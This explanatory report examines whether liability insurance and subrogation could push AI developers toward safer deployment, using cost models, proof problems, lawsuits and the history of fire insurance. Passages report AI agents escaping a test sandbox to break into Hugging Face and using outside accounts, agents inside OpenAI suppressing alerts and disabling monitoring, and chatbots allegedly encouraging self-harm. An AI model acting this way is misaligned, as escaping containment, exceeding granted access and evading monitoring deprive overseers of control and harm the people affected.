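# Whether liability insurance and subrogation could push AI developers toward safer deployment

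## How liability insurance and subrogation can change what a developer does

Liability insurance pays what its holder legally owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending the claim. Drivers, doctors, builders and manufacturers buy it, often because a law or a customer requires it. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) puts liability insurers' share of all payments for civil wrongs in the United States in 1990 at about 93.5%.

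An insurer that pays for accidents makes more money when accidents are rare, so insurers have found ways to make others more careful. They charge risky customers more, refuse to cover customers who lack basic safeguards, and sue outsiders whose carelessness cost them money. Some legal scholars and insurers now propose applying the same pressure to AI developers, the companies that train AI models and supply them to others. The proposal concerns behavioural risk, meaning losses from what an AI system says or does, rather than from theft of its data or failure of its servers.

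An old objection is that insurance could just as well make a developer careless, because someone who no longer pays for an accident has less reason to avoid it. Which effect is stronger depends on the terms of the insurance and on who ends up paying for the harm, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Who pays for one accident

Suppose a property company uses a developer's model to run the heating and water systems of an office block. The model misreads a pressure sensor and opens the sprinkler valves. The water does $3 million of damage to the block and ruins $1 million of stock in the bookshop next door. The property company is the deployer, a business that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. The bookshop is a bystander, a party harmed by an AI system that has no contract with the developer or the deployer.

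Both owners have first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses, so neither has to wait for a court. Their two property insurers pay for the repairs and the stock within weeks, and each owner bears only the deductible, the first part of the loss, which the policy does not cover.

Insurers that have paid a loss can try to recover the money through subrogation, the right to take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2017) gives the example of driver B carelessly hitting driver A. A's insurer pays for A's repairs and then sues B. In the same way, the bookshop's insurer can pursue the property company for using the system carelessly, the developer for supplying a faulty one, or both. The property company's own insurer can pursue the developer for the $3 million, unless the contract between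 the two firms contains a liability cap, a clause that limits what a supplier owes its customer.

If the property company or the developer owes the bookshop's insurer money, that company's liability insurer pays. Any of these insurers may also have a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers against large losses. Insurers need reinsurance partly because regulators in effect require it. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable losses over a year with 99.5% confidence.

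In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) forecast who would be liable under American law for AI harms with different causes. If the system was not good enough for the job, or pursued goals that conflicted with its user's, they expected liability to fall mostly on those who developed and provided it, though a user who knew or should have known the system's limits might also be liable. The flood belongs to this first group. If a user told the system to do harm, they expected the user to be liable, though such users often have little money to pay damages.

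If the bookshop's insurer pays the $1 million and doesn't try to recover it from the developer, the shopkeeper is fully compensated and other shopkeepers bear the cost through their premiums. The developer has no more reason to fix the sensor problem than it had before. A payout changes the developer's conduct only if the money comes from the developer or from an insurer that can charge the developer for it.

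Insurance can also affect the developer indirectly, through the property company. Each insurer in this example does its own underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. The property company's insurers could charge more for a building where an AI controls the valves, and the property company could then demand a better system or change supplier. This puts some pressure on the developer, but not much, because the property company may not know which model is safer.

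All of the direct pressure on a developer depends on liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a Californian report about advanced AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the report's suggestion that insurance alone could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others. They pointed out that a company that does not expect to owe anything for a harm has no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it. Requiring the company to buy insurance would not help much, because the premium would depend on what the insurer expects to pay out rather than on the harm itself.

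### Care, moral hazard and what an insurer can do about it

The economic theory of all this comes largely from Shavell, beginning with Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*. Its core is short. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that makes

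*x + p(x)h*

as small as possible. The company should go on spending until the last dollar on care prevents just a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, a company owes *h* whenever its activity causes the harm, however careful it was. Its own costs are then also *x + p(x)h*, so it picks the right level of care out of self-interest. Under a negligence rule, it owes *h* only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts set that standard at the right level, the company meets it because it then owes nothing.

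If an insurer pays all of *h* for a fixed premium, the company's costs become *x* plus the premium, and it minimizes them by setting *x* to zero. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. People worried about it long before economists modeled it. At the start of the nineteenth century, liability insurance was widely considered immoral, and the Soviet Union later banned it.

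Shavell argues that insured customers still have a reason to be careful if the insurer can see how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. The strength of that incentive therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device but has a hard time judging how well it trains its operators. AI developers take both kinds of precaution. An insurer can confirm that a developer has a filter, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether the staff who read the filter's alerts take them seriously.

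Insurers have several tools against moral hazard. A deductible leaves part of the loss with the policyholder. A risk-rated premium rises and falls with the policyholder's own expected losses. Monitoring helps the insurer decide what to charge. Insurers can also set conditions of cover, which the policyholder must meet to buy the insurance or have a claim paid. An insurer that discovers a breach after an accident can refuse the claim, so conditions can work even when nobody inspected anything beforehand. Shavell notes that if the insurer can establish afterwards whether a required safeguard was running, the threat of an unpaid claim gives the same incentive as a premium that tracks care.

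### A $300,000 safeguard against a $50 million loss

Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. A safeguard costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance and prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. If liability is strict, premiums equal the insurer's expected payments, and the developer minimises its average costs, then whether it buys the safeguard depends on who pays for the harm.

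| Who pays for the harm | What the developer saves each year by buying | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in full | $500,000 | Yes |
| Its insurer, for a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Its insurer, for a risk-rated premium | $500,000 | Yes |
| The developer, up to its $20 million of assets | $200,000 | No |
| Victims' insurers, who recover 50% from the developer | $250,000 | No |
| Victims' insurers, who recover 70% from the developer | $350,000 | Yes |

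The flat premium is bad for the developer too. The insurer charges $1 million because it knows that nobody with such a policy will buy the safeguard. With a risk-rated premium, the developer pays $500,000 for cover and $300,000 for the safeguard, which saves it $200,000 a year. A competitive insurer has good reason to offer the risk-rated premium if it can tell whether the safeguard is in place, but otherwise the developer gets the flat one.

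Alternatively, a deductible could in principle give the developer enough reason to adopt the safeguard. The safeguard lowers the chance of loss by one percentage point, so it pays for itself only if the developer stands to lose more than $30 million of its own money. A deductible of $35 million would be enough, but it would leave the developer with most of the risk it wanted to insure against. Deductibles generally have this weakness for rare, very large losses, because one small enough for the developer to bear is too small to change its behavior much.

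Real premiums also exceed expected claims because insurers must pay staff and hold capital. Franzoni (2026) finds that the efficient standard of care should account for this extra charge, called loading, along with the cost of precautions and the harm they prevent. If the developer's insurer adds 20% to expected claims, the safeguard cuts the premium by $600,000 instead of $500,000, which makes prevention slightly more worthwhile for the developer.

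#### The developer with too little to lose

The developer with $20 million is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. It therefore has too little reason to prevent that harm. Its owners lose the same amount from a $50 million judgment as from a $20 million one, since either takes everything the developer has. In the formula, the developer's assets replace *h*, so any developer with less than $30 million skips the safeguard.

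The $20 million developer also skips the insurance. Uninsured and without the safeguard, it expects to lose 2% of $20 million, or $400,000 a year, while full cover plus the safeguard would cost it $800,000. Most of the premium would cover the $30 million that the developer could never have paid, which benefits victims but is purely an expense to the developer. Shavell shows that a company worried enough about risk may still buy cover if its assets are not too far below the possible harm, but below some level it buys none. So the firms that most need an insurer's oversight are the least likely to buy cover, which is the usual argument for making it compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that compulsory cover strengthens care when insurers can observe it, but tends to weaken care when they cannot. In the second case, a compulsory flat-premium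 policy would give the $20 million developer even less reason to buy the safeguard than it had with no policy.

Having few assets also distorts a developer's earlier decision about whether to release the product at all. Suppose the system would earn $600,000 a year before any of these costs. Even with the safeguard, precaution and expected harm would cost society $800,000 a year, so nobody should release it. The judgment-proof developer releases it anyway because it expects to lose only $400,000.

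A negligence rule would reduce this problem. If courts treated the safeguard as required care, a developer that installed it would owe nothing. The $20 million firm would then buy the safeguard, because spending $300,000 would eliminate its entire $400,000 expected liability. But courts would have to know which safeguards a careful developer would use, and in a young industry they may not.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds little sign that the major AI companies are judgment-proof. A company with large assets would be judgment-proof only in a catastrophe. Smaller developers are more likely to be judgment-proof, as is any developer whose system could cause damage on the scale of a power grid failure.

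#### When other people's insurers pay first

The last two rows of the table describe the flood. The victims' insurers have paid, and the developer loses only what those insurers recover from it. If they recover a share *r* of the $50 million, the safeguard saves the developer *r* times $500,000 a year. That is more than the safeguard's $300,000 cost only if *r* is above 60%. The share has to allow for lost cases as well as small awards. For example, an 80% chance of recovering 70% of the loss makes *r* 56%, which is too low for the safeguard to save the developer money.

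The 60% threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the harm it prevents. A $50,000 safeguard with the same effect would have a threshold of only 10%. Weak recovery therefore still gives developers a reason to buy cheap safeguards, but they will forgo expensive ones, including some that are well worth the cost.

A 60% recovery rate may be too much to expect. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study in which American car insurers recovered 27% of what they paid for collisions. That figure understates recovery when somebody else is clearly to blame, because it includes crashes that were the policyholder's own fault, which leave the insurer nobody to sue. But motor claims are among the easiest to recover, since the facts are familiar and the other driver is insured. An insurer would find it harder to prove that a model misread a sensor.

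Still, insurers recover money through subrogation that victims would not recover on their own. Suppose a $1 million claim has a 30% chance of success and costs $200,000 to litigate. It earns $100,000 on average, but a shopkeeper whose insurer has already paid her would be rash to bring it, because she would have a 70% chance of losing $200,000. An insurer with hundreds of such claims can bring them all and expect to earn close to the average. It has usually investigated the loss already, too. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that subrogation produces more lawsuits, which increase both deterrence and legal costs. The developer's own legal bills add to the deterrence, since a safeguard helps it avoid them.

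### When insurance reduces harm on balance

The developer in the first row of the table bought the safeguard without any insurance. A risk-rated policy did not change its safety, and a flat-rate policy reduced it. More generally, insurance cannot improve the safety decisions of a company that already bears the full cost of its accidents and judges them correctly.

Trout builds his account on that observation. He judges insurance by its net regulatory effect, which is the harm that insurers' efforts prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds. The comparison is with what would have happened without the insurance, typically with liability acting alone. The net effect can be positive only if the developer's incentives are already flawed and the insurer is able to correct them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he does not quantify the corrections he describes.

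Optimism, like thin assets, can lead a developer to skip a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose the founders believe that the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5% when it is really 2%. They think the safeguard saves only $125,000, so they don't install it. An insurer that knows the real risk would cut their premium by $500,000 for installing it, which gives them a reason to do so even if they still believe the chance is 0.5%. But they would first have to buy the policy, and to them a $1 million premium looks like four times what the cover is worth, so somebody else has to require it. Large customers sometimes do. Trout reports that general liability and cyber policies are close to a prerequisite for developers who want to sell to big companies.

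He finds other distortions among the leading developers. They are racing for market share, safety research is expensive up front and benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and one developer's disaster could damage the reputation of all of them. He expects insurers to add less when the victims are the developer's own customers, who can switch to a competitor, than when they are bystanders like the bookshop. He thinks insurers could add the most in rare catastrophes that harm people outside the market, which existing policies mostly exclude.

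Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. They have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. They have also cut prices below cost to win business, accepted superficial compliance and helped policyholders hide information that might be used against them in court. Insurance would make AI safer only if insurers prevented more harm from developers' systems than their cover added. The arithmetic above skipped the difficulties by assuming that a court would trace the $50 million to the developer, that an insurer could tell a working safeguard from a useless one, and that somebody knew the chance was 2%.

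## Establishing that the developer is liable when harm is hard to trace

Suppose the only record of the office-block flood is a line in the building's log showing that the sprinkler valves opened at 2:14 a.m. The bookshop's insurer has paid its $1 million and suspects the AI system. The developer blames a faulty sensor, the property company blames the developer, and the contractor who connected the model to the valves has gone out of business. The insurer can't recover its money unless it can show who caused the flood.

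Underwriters price a developer's liability insurance partly by estimating the damages courts will make the developer pay. A harm that no court will hold the developer liable for adds nothing to that estimate, however severe it is. If underwriters can't predict how a court would rule, they may refuse to sell a policy at all. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that the insurer Mosaic told the *Financial Times* that the industry is retreating from AI risks because people see the technology as too much of a "black box" to establish liability.

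### What a claimant must prove

Most claims for damages against developers rest on negligence or product liability. In negligence, the claimant has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In product liability, the claimant has to prove a defect in the product instead of a breach of duty, but still has to prove causation and damage. Courts usually require proof that each point is more likely than not.

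Duty is easiest to show when the harm is a physical injury. American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who lost only money, so a firm that loses a day's sales because an AI agent disabled its supplier's website may have no claim. It is also unsettled how much care the duty requires. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarizes a panel whose members expected courts to require more of developers, such as designing against foreseeable misuse, studying likely effects before release and monitoring use afterwards.

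To prove breach, the claimant has to name something a careful developer would have done that this one did not. Courts give a lot of weight to safety statutes and industry standards, as an explainer in Lawfare notes, but AI has few settled standards. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, still prefers negligence as the main basis for liability because it is flexible enough to fit general-purpose models and takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. That flexibility also means victims have to argue about safety practices that the developer knows far better than they do.

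A defect in a model can also be hard to prove because the failure is hard to reproduce. Faulty brakes usually fail again when tested, but a model may give a harmful answer only once in ten thousand runs, so a claimant who repeats the question will probably get a harmless one. A sensible test would compare the model's failure rate with that of a safer available design. Claimants can't make that comparison without access to the model, often in a version the developer has since replaced.

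Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach or defect, and that the connection is not too remote. In the flood, four companies were involved with the valves. In other cases, a user asked for the harmful thing, persuaded the model to do it, or ignored a warning. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes sorting such cases by how the user and the system interacted. If the user treated the system as a tool, ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. If the two worked out a plan together, courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional malpractice. If the system departed from its task without the user's direction, courts would borrow from the rules on employees who depart from their assigned work, along with strict product liability. To sort a case this way, a court would need a record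 of what the user and the system each proposed.

Some lawyers think all this makes AI sound stranger than it is. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) attributes the view that AI defeats ordinary ideas of causation to "technological exceptionalism", and observes that human decisions are imperfect too. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court could reasonably infer fault from the event itself, without looking inside the system. She is right about the red light, where the error is plain and there are few other plausible explanations, but there are several for the flood.

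### How weak proof shrinks the premium

The developer in the earlier table had a system with a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. If victims have a 20% chance of proving that the system caused their loss, and nothing else is in doubt, its expected liability each year is

0.02 × $50 million × 0.20 = $200,000.

Before loading, a risk-rated premium is also $200,000, a fifth of the $1 million of expected harm. The $300,000 safeguard still prevents $500,000 of harm a year, but it now cuts the premium by only $100,000, so the developer doesn't buy it. Better underwriting cannot help, because even an insurer that knew the 2% exactly and inspected the developer daily would have no reason to offer a discount larger than its own saving.

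Defense costs slightly strengthen the insurer's incentive to prevent accidents, because preventing one also saves the legal fees the insurer would pay even if the claim failed. If only one victim in five can prove the case, awarding that victim five times the harm would restore the full incentive. But American courts reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, and some states forbid insurers to pay them.

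### An intrusion that the developer admitted

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is about as traceable as an AI harm can be. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. The Record reported that the company had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack.

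Even with those records, Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read.

That admission settles who did it. A claimant would still have to prove breach of duty, but would have plenty of evidence. OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters it uses on released models so that it could measure the models' full capabilities, and it therefore depended on containment that failed. There were earlier signs as well. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that an outside researcher traced probing of Hugging Face on May 13 to OpenAI's agents, although neither he nor OpenAI found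 evidence linking it to the July breach. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals should have prompted a quicker response.

Hugging Face, the victim, has not sued, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. He instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) noted that a co-founder had publicly thanked OpenAI for its openness. Companies in the same industry have reasons to stay friendly that an insurer suing in the victim's place would not share. OpenAI's liability insurer also might not have to cover a goodwill payment, since such policies usually exclude payments that the policyholder volunteers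 without the insurer's consent.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that how it develops models is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Jones, 2026) reports that this is the first state suit over the cyberattacks and that Bonta counts 80 known incidents. The case is three weeks old, and Bonta's claims are still allegations.

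California does not have to prove what Hugging Face lost, which makes its case easier to bring than a claim for damages but less useful to an insurer. Liability policies generally do not cover surrendered profits, so if the state won, OpenAI would have to pay them itself, and underwriters would learn little about what the next victim could recover.

### Suicide, self-harm and violence

When someone is harmed after a user's long conversations with a chatbot, the user's account usually shows what was said, so the parties argue about whether the conversations caused the harm. A user who dies by suicide may have been ill for years, and a user who kills someone makes their own choice, which can break the legal chain of causation unless the developer should have foreseen it.

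A Florida mother brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2024 after her son's death, and it went further than most such cases. She alleged that a chatbot had failed to intervene or warn anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Saunders-Medina. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could be a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. Because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, that remains a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

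OpenAI disputed causation in November 2025 when it responded to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. It argued that he had already had suicidal thoughts for years and had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Jones counts more than 30 further suits against the company over a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Those plaintiffs will have to show that OpenAI is liable despite the shooter's own decision to attack.

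Google faces a newer suit in a California state court. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a 13-year-old in North Carolina who allegedly exchanged thousands of messages with Google's AI tools, many of them about suicide, on a laptop issued by her school. Google built the model and the laptop's software, but the school did not tell her parents for months. A court may have to divide the blame between Google and the school, even with every message on file.

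State governments have again taken an easier route. On October 14, 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable, that the chatbot reinforced delusions and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that the company misled consumers about the danger. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Florida had sued in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of suppressing internal safety warnings. These claims are also still allegations, and OpenAI points to its parental controls and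 other protections for young users.

Under most state consumer laws, a government can collect penalties for deception without proving that it caused a particular death. Such cases can settle for large sums before anyone proves much. Shortly before the eight states sued OpenAI, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An underwriter can learn from a settlement like that how much a developer might pay. But the settlement is a poor guide to which safeguard would have avoided the payment, and the underwriter needs that information to set a risk-rated premium.

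### False statements about people and companies

The victim of a false AI statement usually didn't ask the question and so has no copy of the answer, and asking again may produce a different one. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has better evidence than most. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. It also alleges that none of the pages linked in the summaries contained the claim, and that one customer canceled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown.

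Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Getting from one customer to those figures requires estimating how many others read the summary and never called. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and can point to real lost business. In the January 2026 decision it discusses, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it, and he did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone.

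Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's former chatbot Bard spread false claims about him, including that he had committed sexual assault. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck also alleges, based on the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately built the bias into its model. The judge would not rule out this theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

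A Munich court has gone furthest in assigning responsibility, holding Google directly liable after two publishing companies complained about false claims in AI Overviews. The judges treated the summary as new content attributable to Google, unlike a list of links (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). ASIS International adds that a notice telling users to check the answer did not protect Google, and that only Google could correct the system. The ruling is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims but awards no damages. PPC Land dates it to May 28, 2026, while other reports date it to June 12. Google has said it will appeal.

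### Harm that nobody can pin on one model

An incident is harder to trace when no developer comes forward. In September 2026 the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and apparently failed to hack Library and Archives Canada. Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, quotes Transluce's conclusion that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A developer may also not know what its own agents have done. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' activity at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after an outside group had found it.

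Harm from AI-written phishing is harder to trace than those cases, which left evidence on a particular server. The panelists in Saunders-Medina's summary also worried about AI tools that make phishing more convincing, and expected victims to start suing the tools' developers. Suppose that 1,000 firms lose $50,000 each to phishing emails in a year, and that one developer's model wrote 200 of the emails. Nothing in an email shows which model wrote it. Each firm can show only a 20% likelihood that this developer's model wrote the email it received, which falls short of "more likely than not", so every firm would lose its lawsuit. The developer would pay nothing for $10 million of harm. If each of the 200 firms its model harmed had a one-in-five chance of proving the link, the developer would pay $2 million on average.

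The same rule can make a developer pay too much. If its model wrote 600 of the 1,000 emails and a court accepted the statistics, the developer would pay for all 1,000, including $20 million of losses from other companies' models. In practice, courts distrust bare statistics, so no victim would collect. Some harms have no claimant. If large amounts of machine-written text make people trust the news less, no one person's loss is large or distinct enough to sue over.

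### Better records and lighter burdens of proof

Liability for the flood would be much easier to establish with a log of the model's inputs, actions, version and instructions. Investigators could then replay the event, though they would have to do so many times because a model's output is usually partly random. If the model opened the valves in 400 of 1,000 replays, but in only 3 of 1,000 with a standard safeguard added, the bookshop's insurer would have good evidence of a defect. It would also have evidence that the safeguard would have had about a 99% chance of preventing this flood.

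Replay works only if the developer keeps old versions of its models and someone stores users' conversations, which users may reasonably object to. The logs must also be trustworthy. Boone reports that California's complaint cites an admission by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Copies of the logs held by the deployer, or somewhere else that the agent can't reach, would be more trustworthy than the developer's own.

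Keeping good logs makes a developer easier to sue, so it has a reason to keep few, and its insurer may not object. After the Hugging Face incident, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios, but such a request only covers records that already exist. A rule that counts a missing log against whoever should have kept it would change that incentive.

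The European Union has adopted something close to that. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

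Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, they also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

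That is a big improvement for a family whose house floods, but it would not help most of the victims above. Only individuals, or insurers that have taken over their claims, can seek compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. That rules out Hugging Face, Wolf River and the bookshop's stock. A bereaved family could claim, but the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, and developers will probably argue that a chatbot's advice is information. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who have to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it, and in 2025 the European Parliament declined to object, as Riedenstein recounts.

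### Strict liability and liability by market share

Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, which would make its developers strictly liable. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the Hugging Face intrusion with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1860s English case that held a reservoir owner liable when water escaped into a neighbor's mine. The blog acknowledges that English courts have since confined that rule to isolated escapes from land.

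For an admitted intrusion, strict liability could spare the victim a long argument about what a careful lab would have done. It helps much less when causation is hard to prove. The table below shows what the developer in the running example would save each year by installing the $300,000 safeguard. The negligence figures assume that victims have a 40% chance of persuading a court that a careful developer would have installed the safeguard, and that a developer with the safeguard owes nothing.

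| Rule | Victims have a 20% chance of proving causation | Victims have an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Negligence | $80,000 | $320,000 |

Better evidence of causation makes the safeguard worth buying under either rule. Strict liability without better evidence does not.

Logs would not help the victims of the phishing emails, because they don't know whose logs to ask for. American courts met a similar problem with DES, a drug doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer decades later, when nobody could say which of some 200 manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share unless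 it proved it had not made the pills.

Courts have mostly declined to extend market-share liability beyond DES, and it would be hard to apply to AI. DES pills were made from one formula and were equally dangerous, while AI models, and even versions of the same model, differ in how readily they help a scammer. Market share is also hard to define when criminals can run free models on their own computers.

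Market-share liability would also do little for safety. Suppose five developers have equal market shares and each causes $20 million of a $100 million harm, so each pays $20 million. If one of them halves the harm from its own models, the total falls to $90 million and each developer pays $18 million. That developer has prevented $10 million of harm but saved only $2 million. This is the same fifth it would save if victims proved only one case in five, even though its victims can now recover in full.

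Courts could instead weight each share by how often a developer's models cause this kind of harm. The careful developer would then save the full $10 million. Wisconsin's highest court allowed something similar in 2005 against makers of lead pigment for paint. For AI, somebody would first have to test every developer's models for the same failing, which victims of a phishing email can't do.

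## Setting conditions and inspecting: what fire insurers did for factories and buildings

A fire insurer can profit from preventing fires without proving who caused them, because it pays the mill owner regardless of who was at fault. The owner is also the person best placed to replace the lamps and clear out the rubbish, and the insurer can drop him if he doesn't. An insurer trying to prevent AI harm to bystanders has neither advantage. Even with both, American fire insurers took decades to do much about fires, and the insurers that were best at preventing them were started by dissatisfied insurance customers.

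### A discount refused in 1835

Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Providence, Rhode Island, fitted his mill with fire protection equipment and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. According to Small State Big History, insurers at the time relied on good risks to subsidize poor ones and took no account of a mill's own losses. An insurer that didn't inspect the mills would also have had little way to tell good risks from poor ones.

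In 1835 Allen and some like-minded owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and admitted only well-built and well-kept mills. Others across New England copied it, and they became known as the factory mutuals. The fullest inside account is *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900). Edward Atkinson joined the board of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1865 and ran the company from 1878. He was proud of the system and wanted others to adopt it, so his numbers should be read with some caution.

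Members paid a deposit, and the company took losses and expenses out of the deposits and returned what was left. In 1850 and 1851 the Boston company insured $3.3 million of property for deposits of $33,320, or about $1 per $100. Its rates ran from 40 cents for some storehouses to $1.50 for certain mills. Atkinson understood these rates to be three-quarters of what stock insurers, which are owned by shareholders, charged for the same property. The company could demand more money from its members if losses exceeded the deposits, but in fifty years it never had to.

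The refunds gave the members as a group a reason to prevent fires, but gave each member little reason to be careful. The Boston company began with 110 members. If they had held equal shares, a member whose carelessness caused an $11,000 fire would have lost only about $100 of refund. So the members used inspections to keep one another careful.

### What the inspectors did

Until 1878, an insurer's president or secretary inspected each mill only about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy ran out, and the companies kept no tables of losses by type of mill. Atkinson canceled the policies of mills that could not reach his standard. He set up quarterly inspections, which the companies paid for jointly, and sorted past losses into ten classes. Losses had consumed more than 60% of premiums in one class and only 10% in another. He raised rates for the classes with heavy losses and had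 their owners install better protection.

He also went through about thirty years of fire records and found that broken lanterns were a frequent cause. The inspectors could not find one safe lantern in use in any mill, and Atkinson's company needed five years, working with a manufacturer, to produce one at a moderate price. He reports that no considerable loss came from a faulty lantern after that.

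Overheated machine bearings were another common cause. Tests on the lubricating oil from one fire showed that almost a quarter of it evaporated in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. The company collected samples from nearly a hundred cotton mills and concluded that only one mineral oil on the market was safe. It told the other makers that it would warn every member not to buy their oil. They threatened to sue, then changed how they distilled it. A year later, Atkinson wanted some of the old volatile oil for an experiment and could not find any for sale.

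The oil case is the most encouraging part of this history for AI. The mutuals insured the oil's buyers and had no claim against its makers, just as a deployer's insurer may have no practical claim against a developer. They still changed the product, because they had a reliable test and could speak for a large group of customers.

### Sprinklers become a condition of cover

Mill engineers had been using perforated pipes to fight fires since about 1852. Someone had to open a valve, which soaked an entire floor. Dana (1919) lists several failures of these systems in *Automatic Sprinkler Protection*. At the Border City Mill in Fall River in 1877, someone opened the right valve, but no water came because a second valve farther back was shut. The loss was $398,000.

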